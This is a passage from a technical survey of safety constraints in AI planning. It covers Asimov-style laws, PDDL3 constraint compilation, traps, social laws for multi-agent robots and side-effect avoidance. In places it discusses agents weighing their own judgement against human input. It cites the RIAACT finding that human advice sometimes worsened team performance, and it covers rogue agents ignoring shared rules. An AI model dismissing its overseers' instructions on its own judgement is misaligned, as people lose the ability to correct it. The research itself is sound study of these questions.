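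The research group used Electric Elves for over six months, and in that time the agents made many thousands of decisions about when to act alone. Scerri and colleagues report that these decisions were consistently sensible, but they were judging a system they had developed and used themselves, and the usual harm at stake was a missed meeting. A more informative finding is that users sometimes wanted a guarantee that Friday would hand a particular decision to them, even with a policy that was optimal by its own measure. The researchers introduced the safety constraints to provide that guarantee.

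### Who answers for a robot's mistakes?

In 2009 Robin Murphy of Texas A&M University and David Woods of Ohio State University objected to the laws themselves. The First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, but legally a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever gave the machine the wrong instructions or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods added that robots could not reliably recognise people or judge what they intended, so a robot might be unable to follow the First Law even if its designers had programmed it perfectly.

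They proposed three replacements:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of humans and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in the way that suits their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and in keeping with the other two laws.

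Murphy and Woods's first law leads to ordinary engineering duties. A robot should carry a recorder for accident investigators, and its team should have a written safety plan. Since wireless links fail unpredictably, a robot should know how to return home when it loses the signal. Murphy and Woods found that such precautions were still not standard. They also criticised a culture among some researchers of asking for forgiveness afterwards rather than permission beforehand. In 1995 a team from Carnegie Mellon University set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits, and the authorities stopped it in Kansas.

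The second and third laws replace simple obedience. A robot might ignore a hacker, or ask a superior to confirm an order that exceeds the speaker's authority. Even a legitimate operator need not always have full control. For example, some aircraft software prevents pilots from overriding commands that keep the plane within its safe limits, because a human may not have time to react.

This objection weakens the slogan more than the planning research. Weld and Etzioni, like Gordon, expected people to supply the constraints, and a constraint does not make the machine that follows it legally responsible. But a proof about a plan covers only the model, and someone must still be responsible for the sensors, the operator's training and the decision to deploy. CRASAR's *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics*, a post from a rescue-robotics centre, describes a researcher who told the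 press that a robot met the First Law because it could avoid people, when it was actually avoiding sources of heat.

Etzioni later proposed three new rules for AI in a *New York Times* article. According to Robohub, the first is that an AI system is subject to all the laws that apply to its human operator.

### Asimov's laws as a test case

Some researchers still program Asimov's laws while openly doubting them. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe an earlier experiment with an ethical governor, a component that compares the actions a planner suggests and picks the most acceptable one. They used the laws as a test code of ethics "despite their obvious shortcomings". The laws suit this purpose because they are short and strictly ranked.

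In the experiment, a robot shares a space with a person and some dangerous objects. If the robot predicts that the person is heading for danger, its planner generates points where the robot could intercept them. A simulator estimates the outcome of each option, and the governor ranks the options by the three laws. The robot thus acts to prevent harm that it did not cause, which Weld and Etzioni had called vigilance but only sketched. It can do this because the dangers in its small world were labelled in advance.

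To verify the governor, the researchers isolated it from the rest of the robot and gave it every possible set of rankings for two or three options. Under the First Law, for example, either option in a pair could be better, or the two could be equal. Three options form three pairs, which gives 27 combinations for that law alone. The model checker confirmed that the governor chose an option that broke the Third Law only if every alternative broke the First or the Second. This result holds whatever the simulator reports, so if the simulator wrongly marks a dangerous option as safe, the governor will rank the options correctly by the information it has, and the person may still get hurt.

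Dennis and Fisher also distinguish a correct program from a correct set of rules. Their best example uses a different ethical code, the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. They gave a smart home a value of 10 for keeping its occupants safe and −1 for having the lights on, since lights use electricity. When a fire breaks out at night, people can leave only if they can see, so the house has to turn on the lights. But the lights being on is a bad consequence that brings about a good one. The principle forbids this even though the total value is 10 − 1 = 9, so the house does not evacuate its occupants.

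The software had applied the principle correctly, but the researchers who built it had not foreseen the result and could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. They conclude that approval from the people affected is not enough, because those people could easily miss the same problem. Developers also need to test concrete scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates when there is a fire.

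### What lasted

The idea of checkable safety properties has lasted best. For both Gordon's rovers and the ethical governor, researchers reduced a vague law to statements that a model checker could test. How much of this is due to Weld and Etzioni is less certain. Gordon compares her check for widened conditions with their test for new actions, but she took her verification methods from computer science, which already had a literature on model checking. The clearest link to later work is through Tambe. *Asimovian Multiagents*, a chapter he wrote with Schurr, Varakantham and others, applied the laws to teams of humans and agents and cited both Gordon and his paper with Pynadath.

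Later researchers kept the priority of safety over orders, but in an altered form. Friday's constraints outrank its expected reward, but they are themselves instructions from a user, so they protect the user's authority against the agent's judgement. Asimov's ordering covers the opposite case, in which the agent must refuse a harmful command. That problem remained in simulated disaster response, where human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, took this as evidence that agents should neither accept nor reject human input blindly. A fixed ranking of safety above obedience cannot settle such cases by itself, because the agent first has to work out whether the person or its own model is wrong about the danger.

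## How do planners enforce a rule throughout a plan?

Weld and Etzioni designed their safety check for one family of planners, and using it with any other kind would have meant redesigning it. A more general solution is to put the constraints into the planning language. Gerevini and Long (2005) extended PDDL this way in *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3*, for the 2006 International Planning Competition.

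In PDDL3, an engineer lists trajectory constraints separately from the actions, in either the problem file or the domain file. Gerevini and Long allowed constraints in the domain file with safety in mind, because every valid plan must respect legal rules and operating procedures even though they are not physical limits. A delivery company could put its separation rule in the domain file so that the rule applies to every flight.

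### Five kinds of constraint

A plan with *n* actions passes through the states *s*₀ to *s*ₙ. In the table, φ and ψ are conditions that are true or false in each state.

| Constraint | The plan satisfies it if | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| always(φ) | φ is true in *s*ᵢ for every *i* from 0 to *n* | The drone is never in the closed zone |
| sometime(φ) | φ is true in *s*ᵢ for at least one *i* | The drone visits a charging pad |
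| at-most-once(φ) | whenever φ is true in *s*ᵢ, there is a *j* ≥ *i* such that φ is true from *s*ᵢ to *s*ⱼ and false in every later state | The drone flies over the hospital in a single stretch, if at all |
| sometime-before(φ, ψ) | whenever φ is true in *s*ᵢ, ψ is true in some *s*ⱼ with *j* < *i* | The drone has clearance before it enters the airport zone |
| sometime-after(φ, ψ) | whenever φ is true in *s*ᵢ, ψ is true in some *s*ⱼ with *j* ≥ *i* | After losing radio contact, the drone reports its position |

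These definitions can be weaker than they sound. Sometime-before only requires the drone to have had clearance in some earlier state, so a clearance that expired an hour ago is enough. An "always" constraint can instead require the drone to have clearance in every state where it is in the airport zone. Sometime-after has no deadline, so a single report at the end of the flight covers every loss of contact. For rules with a time limit, PDDL3 has always-within.

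If a drone starts inside a closed zone, at-most-once works better than "always" or dont-disturb because it lets the drone finish its current stay but not return. An "always" constraint would leave the drone with no valid plan, and dont-disturb would let it leave and come back. At-most-once does not force the drone to leave, so the goal must also require it to be outside at the end. Where dont-disturb is the right rule, an engineer can reproduce it in PDDL3 by writing an "always" constraint for each protected condition that is true in the starting state.

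PDDL3 also has soft constraints, called preferences, each with a penalty for violating it. The penalty depends only on whether the plan violates the preference, so a drone gets the same penalty for flying over a playground for ten seconds as for ten minutes.

### Discarding bad states

A planner that discards every state that breaks an "always" rule loses no valid plans, because no later action can repair the violation.

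*Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a planner can reject an unfinished plan for breaking an always, at-most-once or sometime-before constraint. The planner has to wait for the finished plan to judge sometime and sometime-after constraints, because a later action could still satisfy them.

The planner TempLM can reject some plans before they break a rule. It uses landmarks, which are facts that must be true at some point in every solution. In one example, a truck has to swap two crates between depots D1 and D3, and may visit D3 at most once. If the truck goes to D3 first, it hasn't yet broken the rule, but it will have to return to deliver the crate from D1. TempLM detects that a second visit is needed and discards the plan. If the truck starts at D1, it can make the swap with one visit to D3.

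### Rewriting the problem

The simplest form of compilation adds "the drone is not in C2" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. The drone can still enter C2, but it can take no action there, and the goal rules out plans that end there.

A compiler can instead block the entry itself, using regression to work out what must be true before an action for a condition to be true afterwards. For a fact *f* and an action *a*, let Γ_f(*a*) be the condition under which *a* makes *f* true, and Γ_¬f(*a*) the condition under which it makes *f* false. Then *f* is true after the action exactly when the following formula is true before it:

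$$R(f,a) = \Gamma_f(a) \lor \big(f \land \neg\Gamma_{\neg f}(a)\big)$$

In words, either the action makes *f* true, or *f* was already true and the action does not make it false. For a longer condition, the compiler replaces each fact with its own formula of this kind.

The delivery problem has two actions, `fly(x, y)` and `drop(x)`, so it is small enough to compile by hand. Leave out the second drone and suppose there are two rules:

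- **Closed zone:** always(¬at(drone, C2)).
- **Inspection:** sometime-before(parcel-at(E2), at(drone, D1)). The drone must pass an inspection camera at D1 before the parcel reaches the customer.

These steps follow LiftedTCORE, one of the two compilers that Mantenoglou and colleagues introduced in November 2025.

1. **Check the starting state.** The drone is at A2 and still has the parcel, so neither rule is broken. Otherwise the compiler would report that the problem has no solution.
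2. **Add a tracking fact.** Call it `inspected`. It is false at the start because the drone is not at D1.
3. **Rewrite `fly(x, y)`.** This action makes at(drone, C2) true if y = C2 and false if x = C2. The formula is therefore (y = C2) ∨ (at(drone, C2) ∧ x ≠ C2). The second part cannot be true, because a drone that leaves x is not also in C2. To keep the drone out of C2, the action needs the precondition y ≠ C2. The same calculation for D1 gives a new effect: if y = D1, `inspected` becomes true.
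4. **Rewrite `drop(x)`.** Dropping a parcel does not move the drone, so the closed-zone rule adds nothing. The parcel will be at E2 afterwards if x = E2, and the inspection rule then requires `inspected` to be true already.

| Action | New precondition | New effect |
|---|---|---|
| `fly(x, y)` | y ≠ C2 | If y = D1, `inspected` becomes true |
| `drop(x)` | If x = E2, `inspected` is true | None |

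Any planner that supports these preconditions and effects can now solve the problem. Of the eight shortest plans that avoid C2, the four southern ones pass through D1 and remain valid. On a northern route, the drone reaches E2 but cannot drop the parcel until it has flown to D1 and back, which adds four moves.

Other constraints need different tracking facts. For "visit D1 at some point", the compiler would add the tracking fact to the goal and leave `drop` unchanged. For sometime-after, the fact becomes false when the drone loses contact and true again when it reports its position. The goal requires the fact to be true at the end. For at-most-once, the fact records that the drone has been over the hospital, and the compiler blocks any action that would take the drone back there after it has left.

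The second compiler, the Lifted Constraint Compiler (LCC), doesn't use regression. It adds the same preconditions and effects to every action, and these test the state before the action. The planner can therefore choose `fly(B2, C2)`, and the test blocks it only in the next state. Since no ordinary action follows the last state, LCC adds a final action to test it. LCC's formulas are simpler, but the planner may generate more useless states.

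### Traps

All these methods can detect a mistake too late. Suppose a fixed-wing drone must deliver ten parcels and return to base. It enters a corridor between tall buildings that is too narrow to turn around in. The corridor consists of cells K1, K2 and K3, and its only exit is through a closed zone. The drone breaks no rule inside the corridor, but once it enters K1 it can't complete its task safely.

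A planner that only discards bad states has to explore the whole corridor to find this out. It may then explore it again with a different set of parcels on board. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets, so the corridor accounts for 3,072 states.

In 2022, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, adapted earlier work on dead ends to this problem. An avoid condition φ is one that must be false in every state, such as "the drone is in the closed zone". They define a set of states as a trap if it meets two requirements:

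- Every goal state in the set makes φ true.
- Every action that leads out of the set starts or ends in a state where φ is true.

An agent inside the set therefore cannot reach the goal without making φ true. The corridor qualifies because it contains no goal state and its only exit leads into the closed zone.

The planner can learn this trap from one visit to the corridor. It explores K1, K2 and K3 with one set of parcels, and finds that it has pruned every action leading out of these three states. To find a more general description of the states, it starts with one fact for each that conflicts with the goal, such as "the drone is at K1", since the drone must finish at base. It adds more facts only if some action could otherwise lead out of the trap without passing through a forbidden state.

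Here the planner needs no further facts. The drone can only fly from K1 to K2, from K2 to K3, and from K3 into the closed zone. After visiting three states, the planner learns the trap "the drone is at K1, K2 or K3", which covers all 3,072 such states. It then rejects any flight into K1. If it had started from the fact "parcel 7 is on board", it would have had to add the drone's position, and the trap would have covered only half of those states.

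Steinmetz and colleagues also tested traps that the planner computes before the search. The planner starts with every combination of a given number of facts, such as two, and removes those that fail the requirements until the rest form a trap. Larger combinations can describe more traps but quickly become too numerous. With 200 facts, there are up to 19,900 pairs, 1.3 million triples and 65 million sets of four.

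Checking the requirements exactly is also hard, because the planner may have to show that a formula is true for every combination of facts. Steinmetz and colleagues use simpler tests that can miss a trap but never classify a safe set of states as a trap.

### The 2022 experiment

The 2006 competition did little to test constraints of this kind. Steinmetz and colleagues note that its hard constraints appeared only in problems with explicit time. In their later account of the competition, Gerevini, Haslum and colleagues still listed "dealing with strong constraints", meaning hard ones, as an open problem.

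Steinmetz and colleagues therefore built their own test problems. For one group, they took existing problems whose actions contained hidden avoid conditions and wrote those conditions out separately. In one of these, an elevator problem described in their technical appendix, some passengers must never ride alone and others must never ride together.

The second group used road maps. The researchers computed a valid delivery plan, picked two or three of its roads at random, and banned plans from using that combination. They repeated this until no valid plan remained, which gave them an unsolvable problem. Removing the last ban made it solvable again.

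Each method had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem. The automaton compilation in the table tracks the rule with a small state machine, which the planner must update between actions. The derived-fact compilation defines a fact called `avoid` once and requires it to be false before every action.

| Method | Plans found (573 solvable problems) | Proofs that no plan exists (290 unsolvable problems) |
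|---|---|---|
| Compilation: preconditions | 43 | 37 |
| Compilation: automaton | 93 | 40 |
| Compilation: derived fact | 152 | 65 |
| Discard bad states | 271 | 83 |
| Precomputed traps, two facts | 279 | 125 |
| Precomputed traps, three facts | 273 | 137 |
| Learned traps | 269 | 107 |
| Learned traps, starting from two-fact traps | 279 | 139 |

Simply discarding bad states outperformed all three compilations. The avoid conditions were often long lists of forbidden combinations, and the planning software handled these badly as preconditions. If a rule bans 20 pairs of roads, a valid plan must leave out at least one road from each pair. Writing out the choices as separate cases can produce up to 2²⁰ cases, or about a million. The preconditions method repeats this expansion for every action.

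Traps barely increased the number of plans found, but they helped much more with unsolvable problems. In 20 unsolvable problems about hiring cave divers, discarding bad states produced 7 proofs that no safe plan exists, and two-fact traps produced all 20. Such a proof is more useful to an operator than a timeout because it shows that the goal or the rules have to change.

The result depends partly on the choice of problems. The researchers designed the road-map and unsolvable problems so that the avoid condition would matter. In three other domains, the avoid condition let traps rule out only the states it already forbade, so looking for more was wasted work. In one of these domains, repairing fridges, three-fact traps cut the number of solved problems from 21 to 11 out of 24.

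### Planning with many objects

In the hand-worked example, y ≠ C2 appears once and covers every possible flight. This is a *lifted* compilation, because it leaves the variables x and y in place. Many planners and compilers *ground* the problem first, replacing each action with a copy for every valid combination of objects. Grounding turns `fly` and `drop` into 44 flights and 15 drops on the map of fifteen cells, and into 49,600 ground actions on a map of 100 by 100 cells.

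The number of ground copies grows fastest for actions that involve several objects. If one drone can hand a parcel to another in mid-air, this single action has 4.9 billion ground copies with 50 drones, 200 parcels and 10,000 cells. TCORE, the compiler on which LiftedTCORE is based, has to ground the problem before it can add constraints.

Mantenoglou and colleagues compared their two lifted compilers with TCORE and an older lifted compiler, LTL-C. They generated 280 problems in seven domains from the 2023 planning competition. For each one, they found an optimal plan and added a constraint that made the best solution longer. Half the problems had only constraints on particular objects, such as "robot R3 must never enter this square". The other half also had general ones, such as "no robot may ever enter this square". They then gave LAMA, a standard planner, 30 minutes to solve each compiled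 problem.

| Compiler | Problems solved | Average number of actions after compilation | Average compilation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCC | 246 | 8 | 0.003 seconds |
| TCORE | 245 | 21,000 | 4.5 to 6.0 seconds |
| LiftedTCORE | 238 | 7 | 0.02 to 0.08 seconds |
| LTL-C | 158 | Not reported | Not reported |

LTL-C scored low mostly because 80 of the problems use a feature it does not support. It solved 158 of the remaining 200, while the other methods each solved between 165 and 173.

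The lifted compilers produced far smaller problems, but LAMA did not solve many more of them. One reason is that LAMA grounds the problem itself, which creates the copies the compiler avoided. Planners that work without grounding could benefit more, but most have limited support for the complex preconditions and conditional effects that these compilers add.

Only 41 of the 280 constraints were "always" constraints, the type needed for closed zones and separation rules. Most of the others set intermediate goals, such as visiting a particular square. The problems averaged one constraint each, while a drone flying over a city might have to respect hundreds.

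Mantenoglou and colleagues tested that situation on an older set of problems, some with hundreds of constraints, and the ranking changed completely. TCORE solved 227 problems, LTL-C 161, LCC 49 and LiftedTCORE 39. The two new compilers, LCC and LiftedTCORE, could not run on one domain because of a software incompatibility, but TCORE solved 194 problems outside that domain, still far more than either of them.

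If a city has 300 closed cells, a lifted compiler has to add all 300 conditions to the one `fly` action. In a grounded problem, each flight has a fixed destination, so a compiler only has to block the flights that enter a closed cell. The planner LAMA often ran out of memory on the lifted compilers' long formulas before it could start searching.

### What constraints cost

Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete even without constraints, as Speck (2022) explains in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*. A program can solve the problem using an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Grounded problems remain PSPACE-complete when the five constraints are added, because a compiler can remove the constraints in polynomial time.

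LCC's running time grows in proportion to the number of actions plus the number of constraints. LiftedTCORE's running time grows with the product of the two numbers, because it examines every combination of action and constraint. Its running time also depends on the number of facts and on how deeply the constraints nest expressions such as "for every drone".

Speck points out that a compilation can also make plans longer, which makes them harder to find. LiftedTCORE leaves plan length unchanged, and LCC adds one action. The automaton method from the 2022 experiment adds an update between actions, which roughly doubles the length.

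Whether a constraint speeds up the search depends on how many states it removes and how many it adds. Closing C2 reduces the delivery problem from 240 states to 210. The inspection rule then nearly doubles that number, because the planner must also track whether the drone has passed the camera. Ten independent yes-or-no facts of this kind could multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

Constraints also affect heuristics, which planners use to estimate how close each state is to the goal. A heuristic that ignores the closed zone puts B2 three moves from E2, although the shortest legal route takes five. The planner will keep trying states next to the zone before it tries the detour. A compiled problem includes the rule in its actions, so the heuristic can account for it, but longer formulas make each estimate slower to compute.

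Of the two lifted compilers, LiftedTCORE uses regression to reject bad actions earlier than LCC. LAMA was faster with LiftedTCORE on 161 of the 234 problems it solved with both compilers. In one domain, it expanded an average of 224 states with LiftedTCORE and 408,214 with LCC. But LiftedTCORE's formulas were longer, and LAMA solved eight fewer problems with it overall. In a maze domain, LAMA also expanded more states with LiftedTCORE than with LCC, so checking a rule earlier does not always shorten the search.

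## How can a planner protect others who share its space?

In the delivery example, the drones lost separation because the first drone's planner assumed that the second would stay where it was.

Researchers have worked on two ways to protect others. A designer can set rules for every agent in advance, so that each can plan as if it were alone. Or a single planner can choose, from the plans that reach its goal, the one that interferes least with what others may want to do.

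### Traffic rules for robots

In the early 1990s, the Gofer project at Stanford University aimed to fill a planned building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No programmer could foresee how all the robots would interact, and the set of robots would keep changing. If the robots negotiated whenever two of them met, they might have to do so at every step.

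Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, proposed social laws, which are restrictions set in advance on the actions of every agent in a shared space so that each can pursue its goals. For example, if every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two robots meet head-on, and they don't need to exchange messages.

Their case study is a grid of *n* by *n* points with *m* robots. At each step a robot can stay or move to a neighbouring point, and two robots on the same point have collided. The robots receive new destinations at random times.

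The simplest law suits robots without sensors. Every robot moves constantly along the same fixed loop through all the points, and the robots never collide because they all move at the same speed. But on a grid of 100 by 100 points, a robot whose destination is one point behind it on the loop has to make 9,999 moves to get there.

If the robots can detect others one point away, a more flexible law works much better. Under this law, a coarse grid of one-way streets covers the points. The rows alternate between left and right, and the columns alternate between up and down. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and a robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets. Each block between the streets has one entrance, and robots inside it move and wait in a prescribed pattern.

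Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents all collisions. A trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes about *t* + 2*n* steps, so a trip of length *n* takes about three times as long. The delay uses little extra energy, because a waiting robot can switch itself off. The result holds only if the number of robots grows more slowly than the width of the grid. For more crowded grids, Shoham and Tennenholtz give another law, which lets a robot reach any destination in 4*n* steps but leaves it less freedom to combine several errands in one trip.

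### What makes a law useful?

A law that forbids all movement would also prevent collisions, so Shoham and Tennenholtz needed a definition that rules out such laws. They write a constraint as a pair (*a*, φ), which forbids action *a* in every state where φ is true. A social law is a set of these pairs. The designer also lists the *focal states*, those that an agent might start from or want to reach.

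A law is *useful* if, for every two focal states *s*₁ and *s*₂, an agent has a legal plan that takes it from *s*₁ to *s*₂ whatever the other agents do within the law. The plan can specify a different action for each state, so the agent can respond to what happens. A law can be too strict or too lenient to be useful, because a stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent with fewer actions.

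Finding such a law is NP-complete in the number of states. A program can check a proposed law quickly, but every known method of finding one takes exponential time in the worst case. The proof uses an agent that must pass through a series of states. At each state it has a few actions, and each works only if the law bans a particular opposite action. Choosing a consistent set of bans that lets the agent through is as hard as solving a standard logic puzzle.

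Shoham and Tennenholtz did not consider this result entirely negative, because a designer needs to find a law only once, while agents plan all the time. They also identified easier cases. For example, the problem takes polynomial time if an agent consists of a few nearly independent parts, such as its position and its arm, and only a handful of laws affect each part.

### Using a planner to look for accidents

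Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, test a proposed law with an ordinary planner by compiling the law and the agents' planning problems into a new problem whose goal is an accident.

With two drones, the compiled problem contains three copies of every fact. Each drone has a private copy that only its own actions change, and both drones' actions change the third, shared copy. The planner chooses a plan for each drone and the order in which their actions happen. Its goal is for both plans to succeed in the private copies but fail in the shared one, for example because an action becomes impossible or both drones wait forever.

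If the planner solves this problem, the solution is a step-by-step example of how the law fails. If the planner proves that no solution exists, the law is *robust*, meaning that every agent reaches its goal whichever plans the agents choose and however their actions interleave.

Karpas and colleagues show how a designer might use the test on a crossroads with cars arriving from four directions:

1. With no rules, the planner finds a crash.
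2. The designer makes each car wait until the place ahead is clear. The crashes stop, but the planner finds a deadlock in which the cars block each other permanently.
3. The designer adds a rule that cars give way to the right. If four cars arrive together, each waits for the next.
4. The designer requires only the cars from the north and south to give way, and forbids any car to enter a blocked crossroads. The planner proves that nothing can go wrong.

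Each check took a fraction of a second. In an early version of the paper, the planner FF also solved 63 of 66 benchmark problems within five minutes, most in under a second. These benchmarks had no social laws, so the times mainly measure how quickly a planner finds a conflict between unregulated agents. Confirming that a law is safe requires proving that no conflict exists, which can be much harder.

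The basic test assumes that the other agents are only trying to reach their own goals. Karpas and colleagues also define a stricter test, in which the others do anything the law allows to obstruct one agent. A law that passes this test protects that agent even from malicious agents, as long as they obey the law.

Later work lets designers test more kinds of problem. Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, in *Automated Verification of Social Laws in Numeric Settings*, extended the tests to problems with numerical quantities. *Towards a Unified View of Social Laws with Instantaneous Actions* (2025) presents a more general compilation, which works for any planning language with instantaneous actions whose preconditions can be negated efficiently. It performs about as well as the more specialised methods.

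The 2025 paper illustrates robustness with a grid two cells wide and three high. A red robot starts at the top right and must reach the middle left. A blue robot starts at the bottom left and must reach the middle right. On their shortest routes, they meet head-on in the middle row. If each waits for the other's cell to clear, both wait forever. The paper's law adds a rule that robots may move only counter-clockwise, so red goes along the top and blue along the bottom.

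According to the paper, this law is robust. That is true if each robot stops when it first reaches its goal, but the formal definition covers every plan that ends at the goal, including one with an extra lap. If the blue robot has already stopped at the middle right, a red robot on an extra lap gets stuck behind it. A designer who relies on such a law also has to know that the agents will not make unnecessary moves.

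### Generating a law automatically

*Automated Synthesis of Social Laws in STRIPS* (Nir, Shleyfman and Karpas, 2020) uses the 2017 test to search for a law. The program starts with no restrictions and forbids one action at a time. After each ban, it checks that every agent can still reach its goal alone, then looks for a conflict.

With 800 possible actions there are 2⁸⁰⁰ sets of bans, far too many to try. The program narrows the search in two ways:

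- **Conflicts.** Any robust law must forbid at least one action in each conflict that the planner finds, since otherwise the same conflict could still happen. If the conflict involves 30 actions, the program has 30 bans to consider next instead of 800.
- **Dead ends.** If a set of bans leaves an agent unable to reach its goal, adding more bans cannot help, so the program discards every larger set that contains it.

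The best version also counts how often each action has appeared in conflicts, with appearances before the failure counted twice, and tries to ban the actions with the highest counts first.

Nir and colleagues tested eight versions of their program on 91 problems, with a 30-minute search limit. Together, the versions settled 22 problems. They found a robust law for 18 and proved that no set of bans would work in the other four, all of which involved taxis. The best single version settled 18 problems. On the 22 problems, the program tested 33,559 candidate laws for conflicts, and the planner found a conflict in all but 83.

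The laws also varied a lot in length. In one air-travel problem, a version that tries short laws first found one with 4 bans, while versions that keep adding bans before backing up produced laws with 48 or 49. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, had argued for laws with as few constraints as possible, because an agent with more freedom can adapt more easily when its abilities or goals change.

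The generated laws are narrower than the traffic laws for the grid. Each is robust for one starting state and one goal per agent, so a law that keeps one set of deliveries apart may fail when the starting state or goals change. The generated laws also only ban particular actions and cannot require an agent to wait, which was part of the solution at the crossroads.

### Uncertain outcomes and disobedient agents

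A gust of wind can make an agent break the pattern that a social law relies on. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends social laws to actions with uncertain results and replaces goals with rewards.

For each agent *i*, the method calculates *E*ᵢ, the total reward the agent can expect if it plans optimally while every other agent follows a default behaviour, such as doing nothing. A law is α-robust if each agent receives at least α*E*ᵢ when all agents follow their optimal solo plans and obey the law. To find the largest α, the method solves a "worst-case" Markov decision process for each agent.

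A strict law tends to have a high α and a low *E*ᵢ. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of limiting self-driving cars to 10 miles per hour. Suppose a car's expected reward under this limit is 40 and none of it can be lost to interference, so α = 1. Under a higher limit, its expected reward is 90, but it may lose up to 40% of that to interference, so α = 0.6. The looser law looks better because it guarantees a reward of 54, compared with 40 under the strict one.

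This comparison can miss accidents. In one example from Fernandez and colleagues, a collision is a dead end with a reward of 0, the same as every other state except the destination. A law with a high guaranteed reward could therefore permit crashes, and a designer who wants to limit them needs a separate constraint. They tested the method only on toy environments and do not settle how a designer should balance fairness against total reward.

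All these methods assume that the agents obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz called this one of the harder assumptions to drop, and asked how vulnerable a society would be to rogue agents. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. For example, a delivery company might gain by ignoring a rule that slows its drones if its competitors follow the rule.

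The problem is still open. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (Fernandez et al., 2026) describes unconditional obedience as a basic assumption of the field and uses mechanism design, the study of rules for self-interested participants. It also mentions earlier research on social norms that measures how many agents can break the rules before a system stops working.

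### Restraint by a single planner

If no law exists, or the planner cannot count on others to obey it, it can still limit the harm that its own plan does to them. Klassen and colleagues took this approach in their 2022 work on side effects, which are changes to the world that a plan causes and its goal did not ask for. They define three kinds:

- A **fact side effect** is a fact whose truth value differs between the start and the end of the plan, although the goal did not require the change.
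- A **goal side effect** is a goal that another agent could have reached before the plan but cannot reach afterwards.
- A **plan side effect** is a plan that would have worked for another agent before but no longer works, even if the agent could reach the same goal another way.

The shortest delivery in the drone example has three fact side effects. The drone is no longer at A2, it is now at E2, and it no longer carries the parcel. If it flies home after the drop, only the third remains, so a planner that minimises changed facts will send the drone home without being instructed to.

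The definitions give different results in Klassen and colleagues' main example. A robot truck has to reach a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither animal can enter an oily cell. If the truck takes the direct route, the oil blocks all three goals.

The truck can also clean up to three cells, and on a longer route it cleans some cells after reaching them. The beaver can then reach the tree and the raccoon can reach the fountain, so the truck blocks only one goal, the wood. But the raccoon has to take a different path than it had planned. The truck's longer route therefore has one goal side effect and two plan side effects.

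To compare plans, the planner needs a list *H* of goals *g* that some agent *i* might pursue next, each with a weight *w*. The score of a plan π is

$$\sum_{(g,i)\in H} w(g,i)\cdot B(g,i,\pi)$$

where *B* is 1 if π makes *g* unreachable for agent *i*, and 0 if it does not. With all weights equal to 1, the direct route scores 3 and the cleaning route scores 1. If each weight is instead the probability that *i* will be the next agent to act and will want *g*, the lowest-scoring plan gives the next agent the best chance of still being able to reach its goal.

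Klassen and colleagues find these plans by compilation. Once the truck has reached the factory, the planner must account for each item on a list before it can finish. To minimise changed facts, it uses an action with no penalty for each fact that has kept its value and an action with a penalty of 1 for each fact that has changed. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty then has the fewest side effects.

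To protect other agents' plans, the compiler uses regression to find the conditions under which each plan, or its remaining steps, would still succeed. To protect their goals, the compiled problem saves a copy of the final state, and the planner searches for a way for the next agent to reach its goal. It then restores the copy and tries another goal. Protecting goals takes the longest because the planner has to solve the other agents' problems as well as its own.

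### The 2022 results

Klassen and colleagues tested the truck problem and nine adapted benchmark problems, three each about passenger aircraft, robots painting floor tiles, and hoists storing crates. These are the totals for the ten problems, along with the range of times per problem, including compilation:

| What the planner minimised | Facts changed | Others' plans spoiled (of 52) | Others' goals blocked (of 27) | Seconds per problem |
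|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77 | 40 | 6 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 | 7–31 |
| Spoiled plans | Not reported | 11 | Not reported | 6–28 |
| Blocked goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 15–100 |

Minimising changed facts did little to protect other agents. In the truck problem it cut the changed facts from 17 to 13, but the oil still blocked all three animal goals. In one floor-painting problem it even blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. A puddle in an unused corner adds as much to the count of changed facts as a puddle across the only path to the fountain.

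Minimising spoiled plans worked much better, but how much it helped depended on the problem. Painting robots spoiled all 16 of the other robots' plans by default, but only one when the planner took those plans into account. One likely reason for the damage is that no robot can stand on a painted tile, a rule that Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues describe in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*. In the aircraft problem, the number of spoiled plans fell only from 9 to 6.

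The evidence on goals is more limited. In seven of the ten problems, the ordinary plan blocked no goals, so the fall from six to one comes entirely from the other three. Klassen and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept and warn against general conclusions about the number of side effects.

Every kind of side-effect avoidance took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, and irrelevant objects widened the gap. When the researchers added two duplicates of every object in one storage problem, ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but the time needed to minimise changed facts rose from 8 seconds to 213. Their compiler grounds the problem first, and they suggest that a lifted version could save time.

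### Others act only afterwards

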